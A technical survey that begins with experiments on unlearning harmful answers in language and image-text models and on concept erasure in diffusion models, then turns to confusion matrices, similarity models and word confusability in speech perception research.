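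In round 2, the model failed on more keyword questions than before any repair. About 105 of the 161 got the lowest score, so at least 44 of the failed questions were in the retain set. The questions found by searching were also hard to protect: 62% of the 600 retained ones still got the lowest score after round 1, down from 90% before it. The retain loss was not preserving even the questions it covered, so new failures elsewhere cannot explain these ones.

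Ko and colleagues call this an "onion effect", in which repairing one layer of damage exposes another. Two of their other results suggest that chance and the stopping point may account for much of the change in scores between rounds. When they repeated LLMU with three random seeds, training all the weights this time, the average score on keyword questions was 5.24 with a standard deviation of 2.05. Each repair round seems to be a single run, so scores could differ by two or three points even if the retain set stayed the same.

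The stopping point mattered even more. At step 600 of the original LLMU removal, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 forget prompts (4%), and only 0.6% of keyword questions got the lowest score. By step 740, it gave no harmful answers, but 38.5% of keyword questions got the lowest score. Almost all the measured damage near the target came from removing the last two harmful answers. A rule that stops removal when harmful answers reach zero can therefore stop one run just before a collapse and another just after it.

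The last column of the table can't show whether repair reduced the number of failures. Each search keeps only new failures, so the percentage will stay high as long as enough remain to fill the collection. A fixed set of held-out questions would show whether the total was falling.

The experiment shows that one search does not find everything that needs protection, and that putting a failed question in the retain set does not guarantee that the model will answer it. It doesn't show that measured harm is a worse guide than topic or wording, because Ko and colleagues did not run the same rounds with retain sets chosen by a proxy or at random.

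### Models that handle images and text

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed unsafe answers in six categories, including weapons and fraud, and retained school science questions.

GPT-4o extracted the structure of harmful answers, such as a list of steps or a phrase like "pack tightly into", and built 800 harmless requests around it. In one, the user lists two ways of opening a stubborn jar that they have already considered and asks for others. The requests test whether removing harmful instructions also damages the model's ability to give instructions. Since nobody chose these requests because a model had failed on them, their average scores are meaningful for requests of this kind.

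The table compares RMU with SPAR, the remedy that You and colleagues propose. MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests answered (%) | MM-Vet | Answer quality on the 800 requests (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 65.0 | 23.8 | 7.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 1.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Original | 17.0 | 47.3 | 7.19 |
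| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SPAR | 80.3 | 54.0 | 7.16 |

RMU ruined the answers to these requests on both models while barely changing scores on the general test. You and colleagues conclude that all the standard methods cause knowledge holes, but in their own results GAKL is an exception on Qwen, where it kept answer quality at 7.13. But it also failed to remove anything, and the share of harmful requests answered rose to 24.8%.

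SPAR builds part of its retained material from the forget set. It masks the names, numbers and other content words in a harmful example, replaces the image with a blank one, and trains the model to predict the remaining words. It also filters general patterns out of the activations before applying the forget loss. On LLaVA, this preserved answer quality without weakening the removal, but on Qwen, the model answered far more harmful requests than before. You et al. attribute the Qwen result to the model's smaller internal representation and its existing tendency to refuse, which the filter wrongly treated as a general pattern to protect.

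The weight of the retain loss also had a large effect. On LLaVA, SPAR's answer quality was 3.24 with a weight of 200 and 7.07 with a weight of 600. A weight of 1,800 raised it to 7.26, but the model again answered 66.7% of harmful requests. The RMU run also used 600, so the weight doesn't explain SPAR's advantage over RMU.

### Adversarial preservation in image generators

Ko and colleagues looked for damage only after each removal was complete. Research on image generators offers a way to look for it at every training step. Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, guided by a text prompt. Removing an object or style from such a model is called *concept erasure*. A common approach trains the model to produce the same output for the erased concept as for a neutral prompt such as "a photo", and many methods also keep the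 neutral prompt's output fixed.

Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, found that neutral prompts are a poor choice to hold fixed. Erasing "nudity" disturbed "women" and "person" more than it disturbed many neutral prompts. Their method therefore holds fixed whichever concept the removal is currently disturbing most:

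$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{c_a}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ is the noise that the original model predicts for prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)$ is the altered model's prediction. The left-hand term redirects the erased concept $c_e$ to the neutral prompt $c_n$. The other term measures how much the output for the *adversarial concept* $c_a$ has changed, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each training step has two parts:

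1. The method searches a list of words for the $c_a$ whose output has changed most since training began.
2. It updates the model to erase $c_e$ while pulling the output for $c_a$ back to the original.

The retained concept can therefore change as the damage shifts from one concept to another. To save computation, the search covers only the 50 or 100 words closest to the target by cosine similarity, so the method still relies on a rough proxy to choose its candidates. For example, the 50 words closest to "garbage truck" include "bus" and "traffic", but also "divorce" and "yeah".

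Bui and colleagues compared different retained concepts while erasing "garbage truck". Holding "road" fixed preserved other concepts better than holding an empty prompt fixed, and the adaptive choice did best. This comparison supports selecting by measured harm more directly than the language-model experiments do, because the retained concept is the main thing that changed. But it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the most disturbed word and how much from changing the word during training.

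Increasing the search from two steps per update to eight lowered the share of images in which a classifier recognised the retained object among its top five guesses from 83.0% to 71.0%. A longer search may find an unusual word whose protection does little to preserve anything else. Replacing the search vocabulary of 3,000 common English words with the model's own list of 49,408 tokens raised the share of recognised images to 87.2%, but lowered successful erasure from 95.6% to 94.8%.

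### From the most disturbed concept to the best substitute

In a follow-up, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept affected 25 others. Most of the damage fell on related concepts. However, "bell cote" and "oboe", which the model drew correctly only about 60% of the time before erasure, got worse whichever concept was erased. Similarity to the target would not have identified them as at risk.

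Their new method, AGE, trains the model to draw the concept that erasure disturbs most in place of the erased one, and to keep drawing that concept correctly when asked for it. The search avoids synonyms, since replacing "nudity" with "naked" would erase nothing. The table shows results for erasing five of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over four choices of the five. ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation are earlier methods.

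| Method | Erased objects not recognised (%) | Retained objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| Adversarial preservation | 96.1 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

Concept Ablation, adversarial preservation and AGE erased about equally well, so their retention scores are comparable. But AGE's large gain can't be attributed to the retained concept alone, because AGE also changed the concept that replaces the erased one. Turning an English springer into another spaniel requires a smaller change to the model than turning it into a generic photo.

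### A trial removal before the real one

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, measure disturbance once, before the real removal. They calculate the weight change $\Delta_{\text{erase}}$ that would erase the target if nothing else mattered. For each candidate with embedding $c_0$, they then compute the *prior shift*

$$\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}\,c_0\|^2$$

and retain only the candidates whose shift is above the average. If three candidates have shifts of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and only the last one stays. This resembles the one-step check that Dolgova and Stich suggest, except that here it decides what to retain.

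SPEED leaves out the less disturbed candidates because a larger retain set can give worse protection. The method allows only weight changes that have no effect on any retained embedding. With embeddings of $d_0$ dimensions and a matrix $C_0$ of retained concepts, the number of directions left for the removal is

$$d_0-\text{rank}(C_0C_0^\top)$$

If the embeddings have 768 dimensions, retaining 100 unrelated concepts leaves 668 free directions, but retaining 760 leaves only 8. With so few left, the method can erase a concept only by changing directions that the retained concepts use, which damages them. Retaining a concept that the removal would hardly disturb therefore uses up a direction for little benefit. This limit is specific to methods with such strict constraints. An ordinary retain loss allows a little damage to one item if that reduces damage to another.

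### Damage that retention cannot remove

Searching one word at a time can miss damage that appears only when words are combined. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports that erasure also suppresses harmless concepts that often appear alongside the target, and that the usual quality scores don't reveal this. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) gives an example. After Van Gogh's style was removed, prompts that named Van Gogh together with other concepts produced those other concepts less reliably, and their score fell by 12.4%. The paper links the drop to natural subjects such as flowers and trees.

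Some damage may be unavoidable whatever a developer retains. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a lower bound on the average change $\gamma$ in the model's activations for concepts other than the target:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region of activations that overlaps with other concepts, $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and $L$ is how sharply the images can change when the activations change. For complete erasure ($\varepsilon=0$), doubling the overlap doubles the minimum change.

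None of the thirteen methods compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4 combined strong erasure with strong preservation of neighbouring concepts. With STEREO, the target reappeared in response to only 3.5% of indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse, but the score for preserving neighbours was just 18.0. With SEOT, the target reappeared for 24.5% of indirect prompts, and the preservation score was 85.1. Three methods designed to protect other concepts balanced the two goals better but did not achieve both. The comparison did not include adversarial preservation.

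The bound applies to activations, so it doesn't determine how much worse a picture of a donkey must look after horses are removed. The proof also assumes that complete erasure shifts the activations of every prompt in the target's region, including donkey prompts that fall there. A method that could separate horse prompts from donkey prompts at another layer might avoid some of the damage.

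## How perception research measures confusion

A search for failures lists damaged items, but it doesn't show how each item in a collection affects every other. Perception researchers have a standard tool for collecting that kind of information, the *confusion matrix*. They present items one at a time under difficult conditions, ask people to name each one, and count the answers in a table with a row for each item presented and a column for each possible answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one particular error. The counts show the items' *confusability*, or how readily people mistake one for another.

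### Sixteen consonants in noise

The classic confusion matrices for speech come from Miller and Nicely's *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants* (1955). Earlier tests had mostly reported only the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly, which treats all errors as equivalent. Miller and Nicely wanted to know what listeners heard instead when they misheard a sound.

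Miller and Nicely had five women take turns reading lists of 200 nonsense syllables while the other four listened. Each syllable was one of 16 consonants followed by the vowel in "father", so listeners couldn't use meaning to identify it. They had about two seconds to write down each syllable and had to guess if unsure. The researchers repeated this in 17 conditions with different amounts of noise or with high or low frequencies filtered out. Each condition produced 4,000 answers, or about 250 per consonant.

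They also ran smaller tests, including one with only the six stops, the consonants a speaker makes by blocking the airflow and then releasing it. The table shows the results when the noise was 12 decibels (dB) stronger than the speech. Rows are the consonants spoken and columns are the listeners' answers.

| Spoken | p | t | k | b | d | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 117 | 58 | 115 | 14 | 10 | 2 | 316 |
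| t | 74 | 101 | 103 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 296 |
| k | 105 | 109 | 153 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
| b | 13 | 9 | 10 | 217 | 45 | 26 | 320 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 5 | 47 | 200 | 117 | 376 |
| g | 3 | 11 | 8 | 45 | 147 | 94 | 308 |

Listeners identified the consonant correctly 44.1% of the time, and their errors were far from random. They heard *p* as *k* almost as often as they heard it correctly, and rarely as *b*. They heard *g* as *d* more often than they heard it correctly. If any answer from the same group as the consonant played (*p, t, k* or *b, d, g*) counts as correct, the score rises to 93.7%.

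Those groups differ in *voicing*. The vocal cords vibrate during *b*, *d* and *g* but not during *p*, *t* and *k*. Within each group, the consonants differ in *place of articulation*, the point where the speaker narrows or closes the mouth. This is at the front for *b*, in the middle for *d* and at the back for *g*. Miller and Nicely described all 16 consonants by these two features and three others. *Nasality* separates *m* and *n*, which release air through the nose, from the rest. *Affrication* is the friction noise in sounds such as *f* and *s*. *Duration* marks the four long, hissing consonants, such as *s* and *z*.

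Simple accuracy can't compare these features fairly. Only two of the 16 consonants are nasal, so random guessing gets nasality right 78% of the time but voicing only 51%. Miller and Nicely therefore calculated how much information about each feature the answers carried:

$$T=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of all trials in which the speaker produced category $i$ and the listener answered $j$, $p_i$ is the share in which the speaker produced $i$, and $p_j$ is the share in which the listener answered $j$. $T$ is zero if the answers are independent of what was spoken. Dividing $T$ by its maximum gives the share of the information that reached the listener.

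The next table shows these shares, in percent, for three conditions in which listeners identified about half the consonants correctly.

| Condition | Consonants correct | Voicing | Nasality | Affrication | Duration | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 6 dB stronger than speech | 47 | 81 | 73 | 28 | 31 | 16 |
| Only frequencies of 200–600 Hz | 50 | 83 | 96 | 61 | 34 | 15 |
| Only frequencies of 2,000–5,000 Hz | 51 | 28 | 29 | 23 | 53 | 32 |

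Listeners still heard voicing and nasality well in noise or when the high frequencies were missing, but they lost most of the information about place. To hear place as well as voicing, they needed speech about 18 dB stronger relative to the noise. When the low frequencies were missing, their errors were scattered almost randomly across the matrix. A single accuracy score would not have distinguished these three conditions.

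Miller and Nicely checked their interpretation of the errors by merging consonants that differed only in place or duration. This reduced the 16 consonants to five, with *t*, for example, replacing *p*, *t* and *k*. The rewritten passages sounded like a strong dialect or a speech defect when read aloud over a good system. Once they removed all frequencies above 1,000 Hz, they could no longer tell the passages from normal speech. The demonstration was informal and they reported no counts, but it tested a prediction on connected speech, which the original experiment had not used.

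Exactly how well each feature survives noise depends on more than the consonants. In *50 years late* (2006), Lovitt and Allen repeated part of the noise experiment and found that voicing survived less well than in the original, while place survived better.

### Separating similarity from response bias

The errors in a confusion matrix also reflect *response bias*, a tendency to give some answers more often than others whatever the stimulus. In the table of stops, listeners heard *g* as *d* 48% of the time but *d* as *g* 31% of the time. They may have found *d* a more natural answer when unsure. They wrote *d* 414 times, although the speakers had said it 376 times, and wrote *g* 249 times, although the speakers had said it 308 times. These totals don't prove bias, because a sound that resembles many others will also attract extra answers.

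The *similarity choice model* separates the two influences. The psychologist Roger Shepard laid the groundwork in 1957 by treating confusions between stimuli and confusions between responses as independent processes, and Duncan Luce developed the model further in 1963. It gives the probability of answering $j$ when the stimulus is $i$ as

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{b_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_k b_k\,s_{ik}}$$

The bias $b_j$ measures how attractive answer $j$ is in general. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the same in both directions, and every item has a similarity of 1 to itself. The sum in the denominator covers all permitted answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

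Similarity can be calculated directly from four cells of the matrix. Write $p_{ij}$ for $P(j\mid i)$, the share of presentations of $i$ that received the answer $j$. Dividing an error rate by the correct rate in the same row cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ii}}=\frac{b_j}{b_i}\,s_{ij},\qquad \frac{p_{ji}}{p_{jj}}=\frac{b_i}{b_j}\,s_{ij}$$

Multiplying the two equations cancels the biases, and dividing one by the other cancels the similarity:

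$$s_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}},\qquad \frac{b_i}{b_j}=\sqrt{\frac{p_{ii}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ij}\,p_{jj}}}$$

Suppose people identify item A correctly 80% of the time and call it B 15% of the time. They identify B correctly 60% of the time and call it A 30% of the time. The remaining answers name other items. Then

$$s_{AB}=\sqrt{\frac{0.15\times0.30}{0.80\times0.60}}\approx0.31,\qquad \frac{b_A}{b_B}=\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.30}{0.15\times0.60}}\approx1.63$$

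People call B "A" twice as often as they call A "B", but in the model, this difference comes entirely from a preference for answering "A".

The same calculation on Miller and Nicely's table gives a similarity of 0.96 for *d* and *g*, with a bias of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of *d*. The similarity is 0.82 for *p* and *k*, 0.22 for *b* and *d*, and 0.08 for *p* and *b*.

Experimenters can use rewards to create response bias. In a 1978 experiment by Diana Kornbrot, payoffs encouraged people to underestimate how loud sounds were. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, compared several models on part of her data. None fitted very well, but a model that ignored bias by averaging the two directions of each confusion did far worse than the similarity choice model, with an error of 12.24 compared with 0.19.

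The model can also fail, because it has fewer free numbers than the matrix. For 16 items, it uses 120 similarities and 15 relative biases to explain 240 error rates. One consequence is that, for any three items, the product of the error rates around the circle must be the same in both directions:

$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki}=p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}$$

With the counts for *p*, *t* and *k*, the products are about 627,000 and 928,000, and with so few errors, chance could explain the difference. But De Soete (1984) tested ten published matrices in *On the Validity of Luce’s Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data* and found systematic violations of the model's symmetry requirement. The model's similarity estimates therefore depend on an assumption that researchers should test on their own matrix.

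### Distance and Shepard's law

Shepard also proposed that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the *psychological distance* between them. This distance describes how different the stimuli seem to a person, and it may not match a physical difference such as wavelength or loudness. In terms of the choice model,

$$s_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}},\qquad d_{ij}=-\ln s_{ij}$$

A distance of 1 corresponds to a similarity of 0.37, and a distance of 2 to 0.14. Among the stops, *d* and *g* are 0.04 apart on this scale, *b* is about 1.5 from both, and *p* is about 2.5 from *b*.

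*Multidimensional scaling* then arranges points so that the distances between them match these numbers as closely as possible. A map can show *d*, *g* and *b* accurately by placing *d* and *g* almost together and *b* equally far from both. The distances among *p*, *t* and *k* don't fit exactly. The distance from *p* to *t* is 0.51, but the route through *k* is only 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, and on a map no detour can be shorter than the direct route. The mismatch is about as large as the standard error, so it may be due to chance.

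To test the exponential rule, researchers can recover distances using a form of scaling that relies only on the order of the similarities, from most to least alike. They can then plot the original similarities against those distances and see what curve appears. Calculating the distances with a logarithm can't test the rule, because the calculation already assumes it.

In 1987 Shepard extended the rule to *generalisation*, applying what one has learned about one stimulus to another. A person can generalise between two stimuli without confusing them, for example by expecting two berries to taste the same while seeing that they differ. Shepard and Kannappan summarise the evidence as showing that generalisation closely approximates exponential decay with distance in the space that multidimensional scaling recovers.

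Shepard derived the curve from uncertainty about how widely a consequence applies. Suppose someone learns that one berry is edible, and that the edible berries occupy an unknown region around it. In one dimension, the region is an interval of length $m$ that contains the known berry. If all positions of the interval are equally likely, the chance that it also contains a berry at distance $d$ is $1-d/m$ when $d$ is less than $m$, and zero otherwise. Averaging over the possible lengths gives

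$$g(d)=\int_d^\infty\left(1-\frac{d}{m}\right)p(m)\,dm$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability density of each length. If $p(m)=me^{-m}$, the integral becomes $\int_d^\infty(m-d)e^{-m}\,dm$, which is exactly $e^{-d}$. For any single length, generalisation would fall in a straight line and stop at $m$. The exponential curve comes from not knowing the length. It applies to learning from one example, and Shepard and Kannappan note that the theory predicts a different shape as a person learns which other stimuli share the consequence.

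Much of the early evidence came from simple laboratory stimuli such as tones and colours. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the law with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States on three sets of natural images, and found that it held for these too.

### Tversky's case against symmetry

Any map of similarity treats the distance from A to B as equal to the distance from B to A. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgments often break this rule. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. When two other groups of 77 students rated how similar one country was to another, the average rating across 21 pairs was higher when the less prominent country came first.

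Tversky also questioned whether every item is equally similar to itself, as it must be if similarity depends on distance and every item is at distance zero from itself. People sometimes identify an item as something else more often than as itself, as Miller and Nicely's listeners did with *g*.

He proposed describing items by their features instead of their positions. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of items $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

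$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The three terms cover the features $a$ and $b$ share, the features only $a$ has, and the features only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Tversky argued that people focus on the item they are describing, so the features only that item has count more and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

For example, suppose each straight line in the letters F and E is one feature. F has three lines, and E has the same three plus one more. With $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the similarity of F to E is $3-0.2=2.8$, and the similarity of E to F is $3-0.6=2.4$. So F, the simpler letter, is more similar to E than E is to F.

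Tversky took his evidence from confusions from data that Ernst Rothkopf published in 1957. Rothkopf played pairs of Morse code signals to 598 people and asked whether the two signals were the same. Tversky compared the two orders for all 555 pairs that differed in length. People wrongly answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336 pairs and more often when the longer one came first in 181, and the other 38 pairs were tied. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, rising to 4.7 points for pairs in which one signal contained the other.

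This is good evidence of asymmetry but weaker evidence for Tversky's explanation, because Rothkopf's task did not establish which signal people were comparing with which. Tversky inferred the direction from the results.

In his own experiment with letters, 32 people compared a briefly shown letter on each trial with a standard letter they already knew, which fixed the direction of comparison in advance. They wrongly called the pair the same 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. They answered only "same" or "different", so a preference for naming certain letters could not have caused the difference.

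### How much bias explains

A broader kind of bias could still explain such results. As Johannesson recounts, Eric Holman proposed in 1979 that the observed closeness of $i$ to $j$ depends on a symmetric similarity plus one number for each item in each role:

$$p(i,j)=F\left[s(i,j)+r(i)+c(j)\right]$$

Here $F$ is any increasing function, $r(i)$ depends on the item presented, and $c(j)$ depends on the answer or comparison item. In a 1991 review, Robert Nosofsky argued that many reported asymmetries fit this pattern and so reflect properties of single items rather than of particular pairs.

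Johannesson used Rothkopf's Morse data to test a simpler version, which multiplies a symmetric similarity by the ratio of the two signals' prominences. Its error was 0.053, compared with 0.174 for a model that assumed complete symmetry, so adding one prominence per signal removed about 70% of the error. There are 630 pairs of signals and only 35 relative prominences, so if the asymmetries had been random, adding the prominences would have removed only a few percent.

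This result doesn't refute Tversky, since his own model makes a similar prediction. If the prominence of an item is the sum of the prominences of its features, then

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\left[f(B)-f(A)\right]$$

The asymmetry depends only on how prominent each item is on its own, so a confusion matrix can't easily show whether people favour an item when they answer or find that it stands out more when they perceive it. Familiarity alone can increase the asymmetry. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* reports that people's similarity ratings of colours became more asymmetric after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others.

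Item bias probably accounts for much of the asymmetry in confusion data, but the violations De Soete reported show that it doesn't account for all of it. Averaging the two directions of confusion before checking for asymmetry would hide whatever remains.

### Difficulty, rare errors and permitted answers

A confusion matrix is informative only if people make enough errors. With speech 12 dB stronger than the noise, Miller and Nicely's listeners made 366 errors in 4,000 answers, an average of 1.5 for each of the 240 error cells. With the noise 18 dB stronger than the speech, they made many more errors but were nearly guessing. They got 7.8% correct, compared with 6.3% by chance. The table shows the similarity of two pairs of consonants at four noise levels, calculated from Miller and Nicely's counts with the formula above. Negative levels mean the noise was stronger than the speech.

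| Speech relative to noise | *m* and *n* | *p* and *k* |
|---|---|---|
| −18 dB | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| −12 dB | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| −6 dB | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 0 dB | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Values above 1 mean that wrong answers were more common than right ones. At the worst noise level, listeners seem unable to tell apart the sounds in either pair. By 0 dB, they rarely confused *m* with *n* but still often confused *p* with *k*. A researcher who tested only one level could conclude either that the pairs were equally confusable or that one was twenty times as confusable as the other. In *Consonant recognition and the articulation index*, Allen replotted Miller and Nicely's data across noise levels for a related reason. The full series reliably showed groups of similar sounds, but the groups in a single table depended on the order in which the sounds were listed.

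Measuring rare errors requires many trials. If listeners make a certain error 1% of the time, 250 presentations will produce two or three examples on average, and none in about 8% of experiments. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one-tenth its value takes about 10,000 presentations of the same item. Measuring a rate of 0.1% equally well takes about 100,000. Miller and Nicely's design would need even more, because four listeners heard each spoken syllable and their errors were probably related.

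A few answers can also change the estimated similarity a lot. In the test of stops, listeners heard *t* as *d* four times and *d* as *t* four times. If one of those counts had been two, the estimated similarity would have been 29% lower. If it had been zero, the similarity would have been zero and the distance infinite. Miller and Nicely attributed the lack of earlier confusion data to the cost of collecting enough answers. They suggested testing each feature separately, which combines many rare cells into a few larger ones. This works if listeners perceive the features almost independently, as they did in these experiments, but it can't reveal an unusual confusion between two particular sounds.

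The results also depend on which answers people can choose. When only the six stops were allowed, listeners identified *b* correctly 68% of the time. With all 16 consonants and the same noise, they identified it 23% of the time. Their most common error was *v*, which was not an option in the smaller test.

If the choice model were exactly right, the extra answers would lower the correct rates but leave the similarities unchanged, because they affect only the denominator. The similarity of *d* and *g* stayed about the same, at 0.96 with six answers and 0.98 with 16. But the similarity of *p* and *t* rose from 0.60 to 1.08, more than chance would readily explain. The two matrices come from separate experiments, so differences in listeners or practice may have contributed. Still, similarities from tests with different sets of answers aren't safely comparable, and no test can detect confusion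 with an item that wasn't an available answer.

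## How confusable words are predicted for listeners and speech recognisers

Miller and Nicely's table for 16 consonants had 240 error cells. Strand and Sommers (2011), in *Sizing up the competition*, put an average adult's vocabulary at 40,000 words or more. A table of every word against every other would have about 1.6 billion cells, far too many to fill by playing words to listeners and counting mistakes. Researchers therefore predict which words people will confuse, either by counting similar words in a dictionary or by combining measured confusions between single sounds. They then compare the predictions with how often listeners recognise the words.

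### Words that differ by one sound

A simple method counts a word's *neighbours*, the words formed by adding, removing or replacing one sound. The neighbours of "cat" include "cast", "at" and "cot". The count requires only a pronouncing dictionary, and it works to some extent, because listeners recognise words with many neighbours more slowly and less accurately.

But the count gives every neighbour the same weight. "Pat" and "bat" are both neighbours of "cat", yet in Miller and Nicely's test of stops, listeners heard *k* as *p* 105 times and as *b* only 5 times. The count also leaves out every word that differs by more than one sound. Gahl and Strand (2016) point out in *Many neighborhoods* that "fish" and "this" may be easier to confuse than "seen" and "sun", although only "seen" and "sun" are neighbours.

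Where two words differ can matter too. In Mandarin, *táng* (candy) differs by one component from *tāng* (soup), *táo* (peach) and *yáng* (sheep). *The Roles of Consonant, Rime, and Tone in Mandarin Spoken Word Recognition* tracked listeners' eye movements and found that soup and peach competed strongly with candy, but sheep, which begins with a different consonant, competed much less.

The neighbour count is also of little use for long words. In the dictionary used for *Phi-square Lexical Competition Database (Phi-Lex)* (Strand, 2013), words of three sounds have about 20 neighbours on average, and words of six sounds have one.

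### The neighborhood activation model

Paul Luce and David Pisoni's neighborhood activation model replaces the count with measured confusions. As they describe it in *Recognizing spoken words* (1998), the model combines how intelligible a word is, how confusable its neighbours are and how common each word is. An earlier paper, Goldinger, Luce and Pisoni (1989), in *Priming Lexical Neighbors of Spoken Words*, gives the rule as

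$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{S\,f_s}{S\,f_s+\sum_j N_j\,f_j}$$

Here $S$ is the estimated probability that a listener hears every sound of the spoken word correctly, and $N_j$ is the estimated probability that the listener hears the sounds of neighbour $j$ instead. $f_s$ and $f_j$ are the frequencies of the two words in the language. The rule has the same form as the similarity choice model, with frequency in place of response bias. Both build on the work of Duncan Luce, a different person from the Luce of this model.

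To calculate $S$ and $N_j$, researchers take the probability for each sound from a confusion matrix and multiply. Suppose listeners hear the three sounds of "cat" correctly 80%, 90% and 85% of the time. Then $S=0.8\times0.9\times0.85=0.612$. If they hear the final *t* as *p* 10% of the time, "cap" scores $0.8\times0.9\times0.10=0.072$. If they hear the vowel as the one in "cot" 5% of the time, "cot" scores $0.8\times0.05\times0.85=0.034$. With these two neighbours and equal frequencies,

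$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{0.612}{0.612+0.072+0.034}\approx0.85$$

If "cap" were ten times as frequent as the other two words, its term would rise to 0.72 and the probability of recognising "cat" would fall to 0.45. An unsure listener would choose the common word more often, even though the sounds would be no harder to hear.

The multiplication assumes that mishearing one sound doesn't change the chance of mishearing the next. This assumption makes it possible to estimate the similarity of millions of word pairs from confusions among a few dozen sounds.

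The method can also find competitors that the simple count would miss. Goldinger and colleagues used confusion matrices to choose pairs of words that sound alike but have no sound in common, such as "veer" and "bull". They played one word of each pair just before the other. As they predicted, an uncommon first word made the second harder to recognise than an unrelated word did. The effect disappeared when they left a longer pause between the two.

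### Comparing patterns of answers

Raw confusion probabilities are a flawed measure of how similar two sounds are, because they also depend on how many other sounds look the same. Suppose *f* and *v* look identical on a speaker's lips and resemble nothing else. A lipreader will confuse them about half the time. If four other consonants look identical to one another, the lipreader will give any particular wrong answer only a quarter of the time. The raw probabilities make *f* and *v* seem twice as similar as any two of those four, although neither pair can be told apart by sight.

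*Phi-square* avoids this by comparing all the answers to one sound with all the answers to another. Paul Iverson and colleagues introduced it for speech sounds in 1998:

$$\Phi^2(x,y)=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}+\frac{(y_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}\right]},\qquad E_i=\frac{x_i+y_i}{2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times people answered $i$ when they heard or saw sound $x$, $y_i$ is the corresponding number for sound $y$, and $N$ is the total number of answers to both. The value is 1 if people answer the two sounds in exactly the same way, and 0 if they never give the same answer to both. Both pairs in the lipreading example score 1.

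In a less extreme case, people might hear each of two sounds 100 times, identifying it correctly 70 times and mistaking it for the other sound 30 times. Every $E_i$ is 50, so each of the four terms is $20^2/50=8$. Their sum is 32, and $\Phi^2=1-\sqrt{32/200}=0.6$.

Phi-square also reduces the effect of response bias but doesn't remove it. If people never mistake two sounds for each other, but identify each correctly only half the time and otherwise answer *b* out of habit, phi-square is 0.29 instead of 0 because the two sets of answers overlap on *b*.

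Researchers compare two words by multiplying the phi-square values of their corresponding sounds, as in the neighborhood activation model. Adding the results for every other word in the dictionary gives a word's *phi-square density*, an estimate of its total competition. In Strand's database, "catch" and "hath" are equally similar to "cat" (0.27), though a count of words that differ from "cat" by one sound would include "catch" but not "hath".

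### Which measure predicts listeners' accuracy

Strand and Sommers tested the measures on 72 students. Each student identified single consonants, single vowels and whole words from the same six speakers, both by listening over several background voices and by lipreading silent video. Each student did these tasks in a random order. Strand and Sommers then calculated how well each measure of competition predicted the share of students who recognised each word. The table shows the correlations after controlling for word frequency. More negative values mean better predictions, because competition should lower accuracy.

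| Measure of competition | 171 heard words | 149 lipread words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Raw confusion probabilities | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Phi-square density | −0.32 | −0.57 |

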